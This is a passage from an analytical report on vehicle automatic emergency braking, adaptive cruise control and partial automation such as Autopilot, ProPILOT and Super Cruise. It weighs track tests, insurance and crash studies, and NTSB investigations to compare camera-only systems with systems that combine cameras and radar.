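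The radar may also have contributed little to begin with. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle isn't moving towards or away from the car, so the echo has almost the same Doppler shift as one from a lamp post. Software that discounts stationary objects could discount the pedestrian too. Kidd and Spivey did not examine the software, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the radar in these two cars was not a working backup for the camera.

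The Subaru shows that a system without radar can detect pedestrians at night, even on low beams with no street lighting. Its stereo cameras may have given it an advantage over a single camera, because they can measure the distance to an object without first recognising it as a person. The 2019 Forester had been unremarkable in the test of eight SUVs, so Subaru seems to have improved its system considerably without adding radar.

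The Forester did less well in another night test, at higher speeds. In *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 Subaru Forester, which has stereo cameras, and a 2023 Toyota RAV4, which has a camera and radar. Each car approached a slower bicycle from behind at 50 to 70 km/h. Both avoided or nearly avoided the bicycle by day, and at night on high beams. At night on low beams, both slowed only slightly, so the RAV4's radar did not solve the problem. This matters because crashes between vehicles and bicycles on parallel paths account for 57% of fatal vehicle-to-bicycle crashes.

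The clothing experiment also shows that a good test result can apply to only a narrow range of conditions. The CR-V had earned IIHS's second-highest rating in its official night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using standard dummies may lead manufacturers to develop software that works better on the dummies than on real pedestrians.

### Night tests with a Tesla

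AAA repeated the idea with four newer saloons and the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), an adult dummy crossed in front of each car at 25 mph, and the night runs used low beams with no street lighting. AAA does not list the sensors, but the Honda and Toyota have a camera and radar, while the Tesla has only cameras. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision:

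| Car | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The Camry performed best at night and the Accord worst, although both had radar. The Accord did not respond to the dummy in high-visibility clothing in any of the five night runs, while the Malibu performed better when the dummy wore the same clothing. The clothing's effect therefore depends on the system, and radar does not guarantee that a car will respond to a pedestrian wearing it.

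In 2019, AAA had run the same night test on earlier versions of all four cars, and none of them braked or gave a warning in any of the 16 runs. The 2025 Model 3 avoided the dummy in four of five runs without the radar that the 2019 version had. Tesla also changed its cameras, computers and software in those six years, so this doesn't show that removing the radar helped. But the other changes improved night-time braking much more than losing the radar harmed it, if it did any harm. IIHS compared the Model 3 with and without radar in 2021, but could not have shown this because its pedestrian test ran in daylight.

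The Tesla also left very little margin. In its four successful night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it stopped less than half a metre away, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 metres for the Camry. The Tesla braked about 0.4 seconds before impact, compared with 1.2 seconds for the Camry.

The Tesla's results also depended partly on the test driver, who released the accelerator within half a second of the warning. Releasing the accelerator slows an electric car immediately because the motor starts to recover energy. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla never applied its brakes automatically. It slowed enough without them to narrowly miss the dummy in three runs, but hit it at about 16 mph in the other two. A driver looking at a phone might have kept a foot on the accelerator, so AAA's procedure may overstate how well the car would protect a pedestrian from a distracted driver.

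### Braking for a stopped car

Most track tests of AEB use a stationary car, which conventional radar software may discount. In 2022, AAA tested a Chevrolet Equinox, a Ford Explorer, a Honda CR-V and a Toyota RAV4. According to AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios*, the four cars avoided a collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. In the 14 collisions at 40 mph, AEB reduced the impact speed by an average of 62%.

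At least two of the cars, the Honda and the Toyota, had both a camera and radar, but the combined results don't show whether they did better than the others. Raising the speed from 30 to 40 mph by itself makes the test much harder, because a car needs about 1.8 times as much distance to stop.

AAA's comparison of older and newer cars two years later allows a closer look at the sensors. Each manufacturer had kept the same basic set between the two generations. These are the runs in which each car avoided the dummy:

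| Car | Sensors | 12 mph | 25 mph | 35 mph | 45 mph | 55 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Jeep Grand Cherokee | Camera and radar | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 2018 Nissan Rogue | Camera and radar | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 2018 Subaru Outback | Stereo cameras | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| 2024 Jeep Grand Cherokee | Camera and radar | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
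| 2024 Nissan Rogue | Camera and radar | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| 2024 Subaru Outback | Stereo cameras | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Among the older cars, the only one without radar did by far the best. But AAA's measurements suggest that poor sensing was not the main reason the older Nissan failed. At 35 mph, it warned the driver 1.9 seconds before impact, about as early as the 2024 version did, so it had detected the dummy in time to stop.

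The 2024 Nissan began to brake about 28 metres from the dummy, and the 2018 version at 17 metres. Steady braking at about 0.73 g from 17 metres would still have prevented the collision, but the older car averaged only about 0.35 g and hit the dummy at 25 mph. AAA had fitted the older cars with new tyres and brakes, so wear does not explain the weak braking. Nissan seems to have set the older system to brake late and gently, perhaps to limit false braking.

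This makes it hard to rank sensors by counting collisions on a track. The older Nissan could have performed much better with the same camera and radar if its software had braked sooner and harder. Because its poor score reflects the whole AEB system, it is only weak evidence about the sensors.

By 2024, all three cars avoided every collision at up to 35 mph. At 45 mph, the Jeep hit the dummy in all five runs, though its impact speed never exceeded 5 mph. The Nissan avoided the dummy every time at that speed, twice by only about two inches. At 55 mph, the Nissan gave no warning and did not brake in either of two runs, and the driver had to swerve.

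At that speed, the 2024 Subaru warned the driver about 84 metres from the dummy in four of its five runs, but it braked inconsistently and hit the dummy at between 8 and 29 mph. The cameras had usually detected the dummy early enough, so in those runs the problem was how the system responded. AAA did not determine why the Nissan failed at 55 mph. The cause could be software that ignores stationary objects at high speed, a limit on when the system operates, or a failure to detect the dummy.

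### Junctions

AEB that works well behind another car may do nothing when a car approaches from the side. AAA's 2022 tests included two junction scenarios: a car crossing at a right angle and a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. All four cars tested crashed in every run of these scenarios without slowing. In AAA's analysis of crashes between two passenger vehicles, these two types accounted for 43% of injuries, compared with 36% for rear-end crashes.

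Some newer cars have AEB designed for junctions. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (November 2026) reported on four 2026 models. All four avoided a collision in standardised left-turn tests, but three failed when the other car turned into their path instead. AEB at junctions has advanced since 2022, but as with the reflective clothing, good performance in a standard test did not carry over to a variation on it. The article does not identify the cars' sensors, so the results can't be used to compare camera-only systems with fusion systems.

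At a junction, the sensors also have to cover a wide angle, and the software has to predict whether another driver will turn or wait. A forward radar with a narrow field of view would add little there, even if it measures the distance to the car in front accurately.

### The federal standard

The stricter federal rule due in 2029 is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. It requires a system to brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The system must avoid hitting a vehicle only at lower speeds, up to 50 mph without the driver's help and 62 mph with it.

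Braking at 0.8 g, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 mph and about 103 metres from 90 mph. To avoid hitting a stationary car at 90 mph, a system would have to detect it and start emergency braking more than 100 metres away. Braking later would still make the crash less severe.

The pedestrian requirements include tests in darkness with low beams and with high beams. The low-beam tests may be the hardest part of the standard for many manufacturers, given that the Accord and the Malibu hit AAA's dummy in most of their night runs at only 25 mph. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian and clarified the rules for warnings (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). It rejected the other changes that petitioners had requested.

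The standard specifies performance and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. In NHTSA's own tests for the rule, a 2023 Toyota Corolla hybrid with a single camera and radar met the requirements for avoiding other vehicles, so existing AEB that combines the two sensors could meet that part of the standard. But one successful car doesn't show that radar is necessary, and the results for the older Nissan and Jeep show that having both sensors isn't enough.

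In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The agency has proposed delaying the mandate's deadline to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers and to September 2032 for small manufacturers.

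In a statement quoted by Perez, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group found the proposal especially hard to understand because the government is also trying to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking too.

The proposal would also add a procedure to check that AEB detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. This matters for any car whose software cannot brake for a pedestrian without a working camera. None of the tests described here covered a dirty lens or heavy rain, the conditions in which a radar that could trigger braking by itself would be most useful. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, which could increase if carmakers set their systems to brake earlier to meet the standard.

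## Adaptive cruise control and partial automation

Crash records for adaptive cruise control (ACC) and partial automation are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to switch these systems on. The records might still show how well a car's sensors support continuous driving, since these systems are closer to self-driving than AEB is.

ACC can act on weaker evidence than AEB because slowing gently by mistake does little harm. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes tests in which five cars approached a stationary target at 31 mph. Two Teslas hit it with ACC off and AEB on, but with ACC on they braked earlier, at a gentle 0.2 to 0.3 g, and avoided it. Each car had the same sensors in both tests, so the improvement came from how the software used them.

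The cars did less well on public roads, where every car except a Tesla Model 3 failed at some point to respond to a stopped vehicle. A Mercedes E-Class travelling at 55 mph briefly detected a pickup waiting at a traffic light, then lost track of it and kept going until the driver braked. The Model 3, however, slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, including seven times where trees cast shadows on the road. Tesla still fitted radar in 2018, but shadows produce no radar echo, so if shadows caused the slowing, the car was responding to the camera image alone.

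### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

The best-known early claim about partial automation came from NHTSA's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which the agency closed in January 2017. NHTSA reported that crashes in which an airbag deployed had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles after the cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Tesla cited this reduction of almost 40% as evidence of Autopilot's safety.

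Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued to obtain the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. Many of the cars were missing some of their mileage from before Autosteer, and NHTSA had in effect counted the missing miles as zero. If a fleet had 10 crashes in 10 million miles before Autosteer and 10 more in the next 10 million, its true crash rate would be unchanged at 1 per million miles. But if 4 million of the earlier miles were missing, the earlier rate would appear to be 1.67 per million, and Autosteer would appear to have prevented 40% of crashes.

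Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records, and among these the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. This shows that the 40% figure depended on the missing mileage data. It isn't good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet.

Another problem is that the miles before Autosteer probably included some without AEB, since Tesla activated AEB in March 2015 and Autopilot that October, according to IIHS. HLDI tried to reduce this problem by using only the nine months before Autopilot as its baseline. Claims for damage to the Teslas themselves fell by 13% once Autopilot was available, but claims for damage to other people's property and for injuries did not change. If Autopilot had prevented many rear-end crashes, property damage claims should have fallen too. The same update added automatic parking,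 and HLDI did not know which owners had bought Autopilot or were using it.

### Nissan's ProPILOT Assist

Nissan sold its Rogue SUV with AEB alone, with AEB and ACC, or with both plus ProPILOT Assist, which adds steering. Researchers could therefore look for the effect of each addition. Radar controlled the braking in all versions, so the Rogue studies do not compare sensors.

*Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (HLDI, 2019) found that cars with ProPILOT had 12% fewer property damage claims and 43% fewer claims for injuries to other people than expected from their other features. Neither result was statistically significant, and ProPILOT cars accounted for only about 9,000 insured vehicle years. HLDI repeated the study in 2021 with more data and found that AEB reduced property damage claims by 8%, and that neither ACC nor ProPILOT reduced them further.

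Insurance data do not record the type of road, so a benefit on freeways could disappear among claims from car parks and city streets. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to count only the crashes that ProPILOT might prevent. These are the rear-end crashes in which a Rogue from model years 2017 to 2019 hit the vehicle ahead, with the rate per 100 million miles in brackets:

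| Equipment | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| No AEB | 525 (15.9) | 597 (18.1) |
| AEB | 422 (11.7) | 432 (12.0) |
| AEB and ACC | 107 (10.7) | 121 (12.1) |
| AEB, ACC and steering (ProPILOT) | 73 (8.9) | 54 (6.6) |

After adjustment for state, model year and the driver's age and sex, cars with ProPILOT had 26% fewer crashes on freeways and 43% fewer on slower roads than cars with AEB alone. Drivers rarely use ProPILOT on slower roads, and below 37 mph it steers only when following another vehicle. A feature that was mostly switched off can't have prevented 43% of crashes, so the cars or their owners must have differed in some other way. That difference could also explain the freeway result.

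If the slower roads serve as a control, ProPILOT looks harmful. Dividing the freeway rate ratio of 0.74 by the slow-road ratio of 0.57 gives 1.30, or 30% more freeway crashes than expected. But the uncertainty range is wide, from roughly 17% fewer crashes than expected to twice as many. Cicchino also had only each car's total mileage, not its mileage on each type of road. If owners of ProPILOT cars drove a larger share of their miles on freeways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads for that reason alone.

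ProPILOT cars also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than cars with only lane departure prevention. This difference also appeared on slow roads and was largest in the dark. IIHS (2024) suggests that headlights explain part of it, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight types.

The evidence is not strong enough to rule out a safety benefit from partial automation, although IIHS president David Harkey compared it to "power windows or heated seats". In one field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used partial automation for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles. At that rate of use, a system that halved crashes while it was on would reduce freeway crashes by just 4% to 10%, too little for a study of this size to detect.

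The estimates for ACC alone are also inconclusive. Rogues with ACC and AEB had 10% fewer freeway rear-end crashes than those with AEB alone, but the confidence interval runs from 31% fewer to 18% more. In HLDI's 2019 study, Rogues with ACC had 4% more property damage claims, also not a statistically significant difference. A companion study of three other Nissan models found statistically significant reductions with ACC of 8% in property damage claims and 17% in injury claims.

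HLDI considers the companion study better at isolating ACC, because ACC on the Rogue usually came with other features. Yet an 8% reduction in all property damage claims seems too large for a feature that people use mainly on freeways. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States. Some of the 8% probably comes from differences between buyers.

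### BMW's driver-assistance packages

BMW's results are more relevant to the sensor question, though by accident. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared several packages with cars that had none of their features:

| Package | Property damage claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | 12.8% fewer | 9.6% to 15.8% |
| AEB and ACC | 24.7% fewer | 13.0% to 34.8% |
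| AEB, ACC and steering | 25.0% fewer | 21.0% to 28.8% |

Adding steering made almost no difference. Cars with the fullest package had about 14% fewer claims than cars with AEB but no ACC, a gap much too large to be due to chance. ACC may not be the reason, because those cars also had a better version of AEB. Cicchino found that BMW's AEB used only radar on cars without ACC, and on some models worked only up to 35 mph. On cars with ACC, it combined radar with a camera and worked at all speeds.

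HLDI describes the basic system as using a camera instead of radar, but agrees that the version with both sensors covered a wider range of speeds. The extra reduction could therefore come from ACC, the second sensor or the system's ability to work at higher speeds, much as GM's 50 mph limit complicated the comparison between its two types of AEB. Cicchino left BMW's rear-end crashes out of the 2024 study for this reason. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departure crashes on freeways than those with only lane departure prevention, a difference well within the range of chance.

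### Super Cruise

GM's Super Cruise steers without the driver's hands on the wheel, but only on roads that GM has mapped, and a camera monitors the driver's face. In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with similar Cadillacs that did not, and checked whether the system was on at the time of each crash. Both groups had fusion AEB.

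The researchers began with 2,351 crashes in 12 states, but the number they could use shrank quickly:

| Crashes | Number |
|---|---|
| On roads where Super Cruise works | 276 |
| Involving a car with Super Cruise | 18 |
| Of a type that Super Cruise might affect | 11 |
| With a known system status | 8 |
| With Super Cruise on at or around the time | 1 |

Owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their freeway driving, so if it had no effect on risk, between one and two of the eight crashes should have happened while it was on, and one did. Even zero would have been weak evidence of a benefit, because a system with no effect would have a zero count about a fifth of the time by chance.

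Leslie and colleagues also compared cars that had Super Cruise, whether or not it was on, with cars that did not. The odds of hitting the vehicle ahead were about 40% lower with Super Cruise, but this estimate rests on only two such crashes in the equipped cars, and the confidence interval runs from 87% lower to 160% higher. Sideswipes appeared more common with Super Cruise, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

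Settling the matter would require a much larger sample. If Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while on, and drivers used it for 20% of their driving, it would prevent only 4% overall. Leslie and colleagues calculate that researchers would need 14,542 relevant crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, if a quarter of the cars had the system. If drivers used it twice as often, 3,584 would be enough.

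### Following distance, speed and attention

Because crashes are rare, researchers also study how people drive with these systems on. Cicchino cites simulator and road studies in which drivers using ACC kept longer gaps and less often tailgated, changed lanes or braked hard, all of which should reduce risk.

*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, examined 14 months of data that GM cars transmitted in 2020 and 2021. The 2,642 Cadillacs with Super Cruise covered 1.7 million miles with the system on. On freeways compatible with Super Cruise, neither these cars nor a comparison group with only adaptive cruise control had a crash severe enough to trigger an automatic emergency call.

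The researchers compared Super Cruise with manual or ACC driving on the same stretches of road at similar times of day. The odds of braking harder than 2.6 metres per second squared were 1.7 times as high without Super Cruise. That threshold is only about 0.27 g, far below the braking in an emergency stop. Pressing the brake pedal also switches Super Cruise off, so some of a driver's hardest braking may not have been counted as Super Cruise driving. When the system prompted the driver to take over somewhere other than an exit, hard braking in the next five seconds was more common than in matched driving, even after accounting for the slowing that usually comes with a handover. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the driver or the car was braking.

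In free-flowing traffic, typical speeds with Super Cruise or ACC were within half a mile per hour of those in manual driving, and top speeds were 1 to 2 mph lower. In slower traffic, typical speeds were about 2 to 3 mph higher than in manual driving.

The evidence on attention is less favourable. Several studies that Cicchino cites found that drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer, and did more things unrelated to driving. In the GM data, drivers responded to 91% of Super Cruise's attention reminders before the alerts escalated. But in 32% of the cars whose owners used Super Cruise, the system locked the driver out for the rest of a trip at least once after classifying them as unresponsive.

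Changes like these can cancel the benefit of better sensing. Suppose a partial automation system misses 10 hazards per million miles and the driver fails to catch one in five, resulting in two crashes. If better sensors reduce the misses to eight, but the driver comes to trust the system and fails to catch one in four, there are still two crashes. Similarly, if ACC lengthens the gap to the car ahead from 1.5 to 2 seconds, a driver who takes half a second longer to notice a problem uses up the extra time.

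Nobody has measured whether this happens often enough to explain the weak crash results, and low use could explain them equally well. Systems also differ in how they keep drivers attentive. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives Super Cruise on a 2023–24 GMC Sierra the top mark for attention reminders and the lowest for driver monitoring, while BMW's system on the X1 gets the lowest mark for reminders. Differences in crash rates between cars like these would reflect such differences as well as any effect of the sensors.

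### ACC with and without radar

The GM field study also compared camera-based ACC with a version that used both radar and a camera. LeBlanc and colleagues calculated the odds of braking harder than 2.6 metres per second squared with ACC on, relative to manual driving:

| Vehicles | ACC sensors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,196 Cadillac saloons | Radar and camera | 0.60 |
| 2,187 pickups | Camera | 0.59 |
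| 2,206 SUVs | Camera | 0.73 |

The pickups did as well without radar as the saloons did with it. The SUVs did somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because each type of vehicle had only one kind of ACC, the effect of the sensors cannot be separated from differences in how people drive saloons, pickups and SUVs. The results suggest that a camera can be good enough for following traffic smoothly. They do not show how often either kind of ACC misses a hazard, or how many crashes radar prevents.

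Drivers also tend to avoid using ACC in some of the conditions where radar should help most. The odds of using ACC on a trip were about half as high in heavy rain as in dry weather. They were higher at night than during the day, probably because there was less traffic. The study did not compare the two kinds of ACC separately in darkness or rain.

Super Cruise can also hand control back to the driver when its sensors have problems. Ice on the radar cover, for instance, can trigger a takeover request even though the camera may still be working. System faults of all kinds accounted for about 2% (roughly 2,750) of the 137,548 takeover requests that LeBlanc and colleagues analysed. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to these, during which a car at 67 mph travels about 80 metres.

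## What defect and crash investigations reveal

When a car fails to brake, investigators can sometimes tell from its recorded data where the failure arose. The sensors may have missed the obstacle, or the software may have misidentified it, predicted its movement wrongly or decided not to brake. Crash statistics rarely separate these causes, even though adding another sensor helps mainly with the first.

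A single case can't show how common a failure is. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian there in 2018. One crash in 50,000 trips is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million. Investigators also study crashes that happened, not those that radar or lidar prevented, so their cases provide more evidence of extra sensors failing than of them working.

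*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) points out that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes. The fullest public accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

### Williston: two sensors with the same blind spot

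On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer without braking. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the recorded data contained no sign that the car had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

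Poor visibility doesn't explain this. The day was clear, and the car was heading east in the late afternoon, with the sun behind it. When it closed its own inquiry, NHTSA (2017) calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. Braking at 0.8 g, the car could have stopped in about 70 metres, a distance it covered in roughly two seconds.

The car had a radar and a camera. NHTSA says that automatic braking required "agreement from both sensor systems", which is the "both" rule. According to the NTSB, the radar only had to confirm objects that the camera could not classify as vehicles. The camera software had learned to identify vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

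The two sensors work on different physical principles, but their designers had prepared both for rear-end crashes. This shared assumption about what the car would meet led to a common-cause failure. Changing to the "either" rule would have helped only if one sensor's software had reported the trailer, and there is no record that either did. Investigators could not check what the camera had recorded because the images they recovered came from an unrelated earlier event.

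A lidar would probably have measured the side of the trailer as a solid surface, even if the software didn't recognise it as a lorry. But Tesla would also have had to let the car brake for an unidentified surface crossing the road. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed AEB to brake for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. In an earlier research project, carmakers had found that no configuration of sensors responded reliably in tests with crossing vehicles, and noted that braking for these vehicles might also cause more false braking.

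NHTSA then ran track tests on a Model S and a Mercedes C300. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The agency found no defect, because the Tesla's AEB had performed as designed. NHTSA was judging the product by the standards of its time, so its finding doesn't mean that the sensing was adequate for a car without an attentive driver.

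The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot, which the system's design had allowed. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Teslas of that period also failed to brake for hazards other than crossing traffic. IIHS describes a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, in which a Model X on Autopilot sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds and hit a highway barrier without emergency braking. Two months later, a Model S hit the back of a fire engine in Utah without slowing, and the driver told police that Autopilot had been on. Tesla still fitted radar to its cars then. Both crashes are consistent with software that discounts stationary objects, although IIHS's accounts do not establish the cause.

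### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detection

Uber's test car in Tempe had far more sensors: one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software interpreted her:

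| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
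| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. It had reported no sensor faults during the trip.

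The main failure came after the software had detected the pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second. Lidar can easily measure that movement, but the software has to compare the two positions to determine that she is crossing. Without the earlier positions, it treated her as standing still or, once it had kept the same label for a moment, as travelling along the next lane like ordinary traffic. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, unless it had tracked them consistently as pedestrians.

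Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and restricted how quickly the deceleration could increase. Within those limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time from 45 mph. The radar had detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact. The car could still have stopped if the software had recognised as late as 2.6 seconds before impact that she was crossing.

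By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits, but it could still slow down. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe.

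The Volvo's factory-fitted AEB, which used only a radar and a camera, might have done better than Uber's system with far fewer sensors. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its AEB avoided her in 17. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulated AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car at that point usually gave her time to walk clear.

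Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favours its system. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

Uber had disabled Volvo's AEB during automated driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. This is a practical example of Musk's concern that extra sensors can conflict. Uber later changed its radars' frequency so that both systems could run at once. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, gradually removed the one-second pause, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

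Another sensor probably would not have changed the outcome, since the car had already detected the woman in time. The radar and lidar did give the software extra time, although it did not use it. In recordings from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her. The exact amount of extra time is uncertain, because the recordings can't show when camera software might have detected her, and the NTSB's investigators could see much further at the site than one of the videos suggested.

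### Complaints about false braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened separate inquiries into false braking by Teslas and Hondas. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, a group of about 416,000 vehicles, most of which had no radar. It also had 278 complaints about Honda CR-Vs and Accords, which combined radar with a camera. That group included about 1.7 million vehicles.

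That is about 0.85 complaints per 1,000 Teslas and 0.16 per 1,000 Hondas, a fivefold difference. The gap in yearly rates was even larger, because the Honda complaints had accumulated over a longer period. At first sight, these rates suggest that removing radar made false braking much more common.

But the two inquiries concerned different features. The Honda inquiry was about AEB, whereas the Tesla complaints mostly described sudden slowing with cruise control or Autopilot on, and those features act far more often and on weaker evidence than AEB does. The Model 3 in the IIHS road test described earlier still had radar, yet it slowed unexpectedly about once every 15 miles with ACC on. A fair test of removing radar would compare the same feature in Teslas built before and after the change.

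Complaint counts also depend heavily on publicity. Within a few months of opening the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as at the start. False braking is unlikely to have doubled in that time, and many of the new complaints probably came from owners who had heard about the inquiry. If the share of drivers who report false braking after experiencing it rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the count doubles without any change in the cars.

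The Honda inquiry at least shows that combining radar and a camera does not prevent complaints about false braking. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3 million vehicles. The Tesla inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis.

### How often AEB brakes

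Data recorded by cars doesn't depend on which drivers choose to complain. For *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2018), Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues collected data for a year from 1,021 Cadillacs with radar and cameras. The cars covered 11.9 million miles and recorded 1,237 activations. In 258 of these, the system only strengthened the driver's own emergency braking. AEB itself braked in the other 979, about once every 12,000 miles.

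The study did not measure what share of these activations were false, because it had no video of the road. But even if all of them were, these cars braked falsely at most about once every 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. Many activations were also too brief, or happened at too low a speed, to matter. AEB braked for at least 0.16 seconds at more than 10 mph only 254 times, or about once every 47,000 miles. When the system that boosts the driver's braking was not also triggered, these activations slowed the car by less than 1 mph on average.

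Flannagan and colleagues examined the 20 activations with the largest reductions in speed and judged one to be potentially unwanted. This result can't reliably estimate the share of all AEB activations that are false. Even if the 20 had been chosen at random, one in 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 0.1% to 25%. Selecting the largest speed reductions may also have excluded most false activations, because a system that brakes for a phantom object may release the brakes as soon as the object disappears.

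The researchers also looked for places where AEB had activated more than once, because a bridge or road sign that causes a sensor error should do so repeatedly. They found 55 such places. At 49 of them the average speed was below 10 mph, and nearly all of those 49 were in driveways or car parks. No two cars had repeat activations at the same place, but this is only weak evidence against such sensor errors, because about 1,000 cars spread across 46 states would seldom pass the same bridge.

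Drivers kept full automatic braking switched on for 96% of their driving time. That suggests false braking rarely annoyed them enough to turn it off, although it was the factory setting and some may never have looked for the menu. The study shows that AEB combining cameras and radar can keep false braking rare enough for drivers to tolerate, but it included no camera-only cars, so it cannot show whether radar reduced false braking.

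### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

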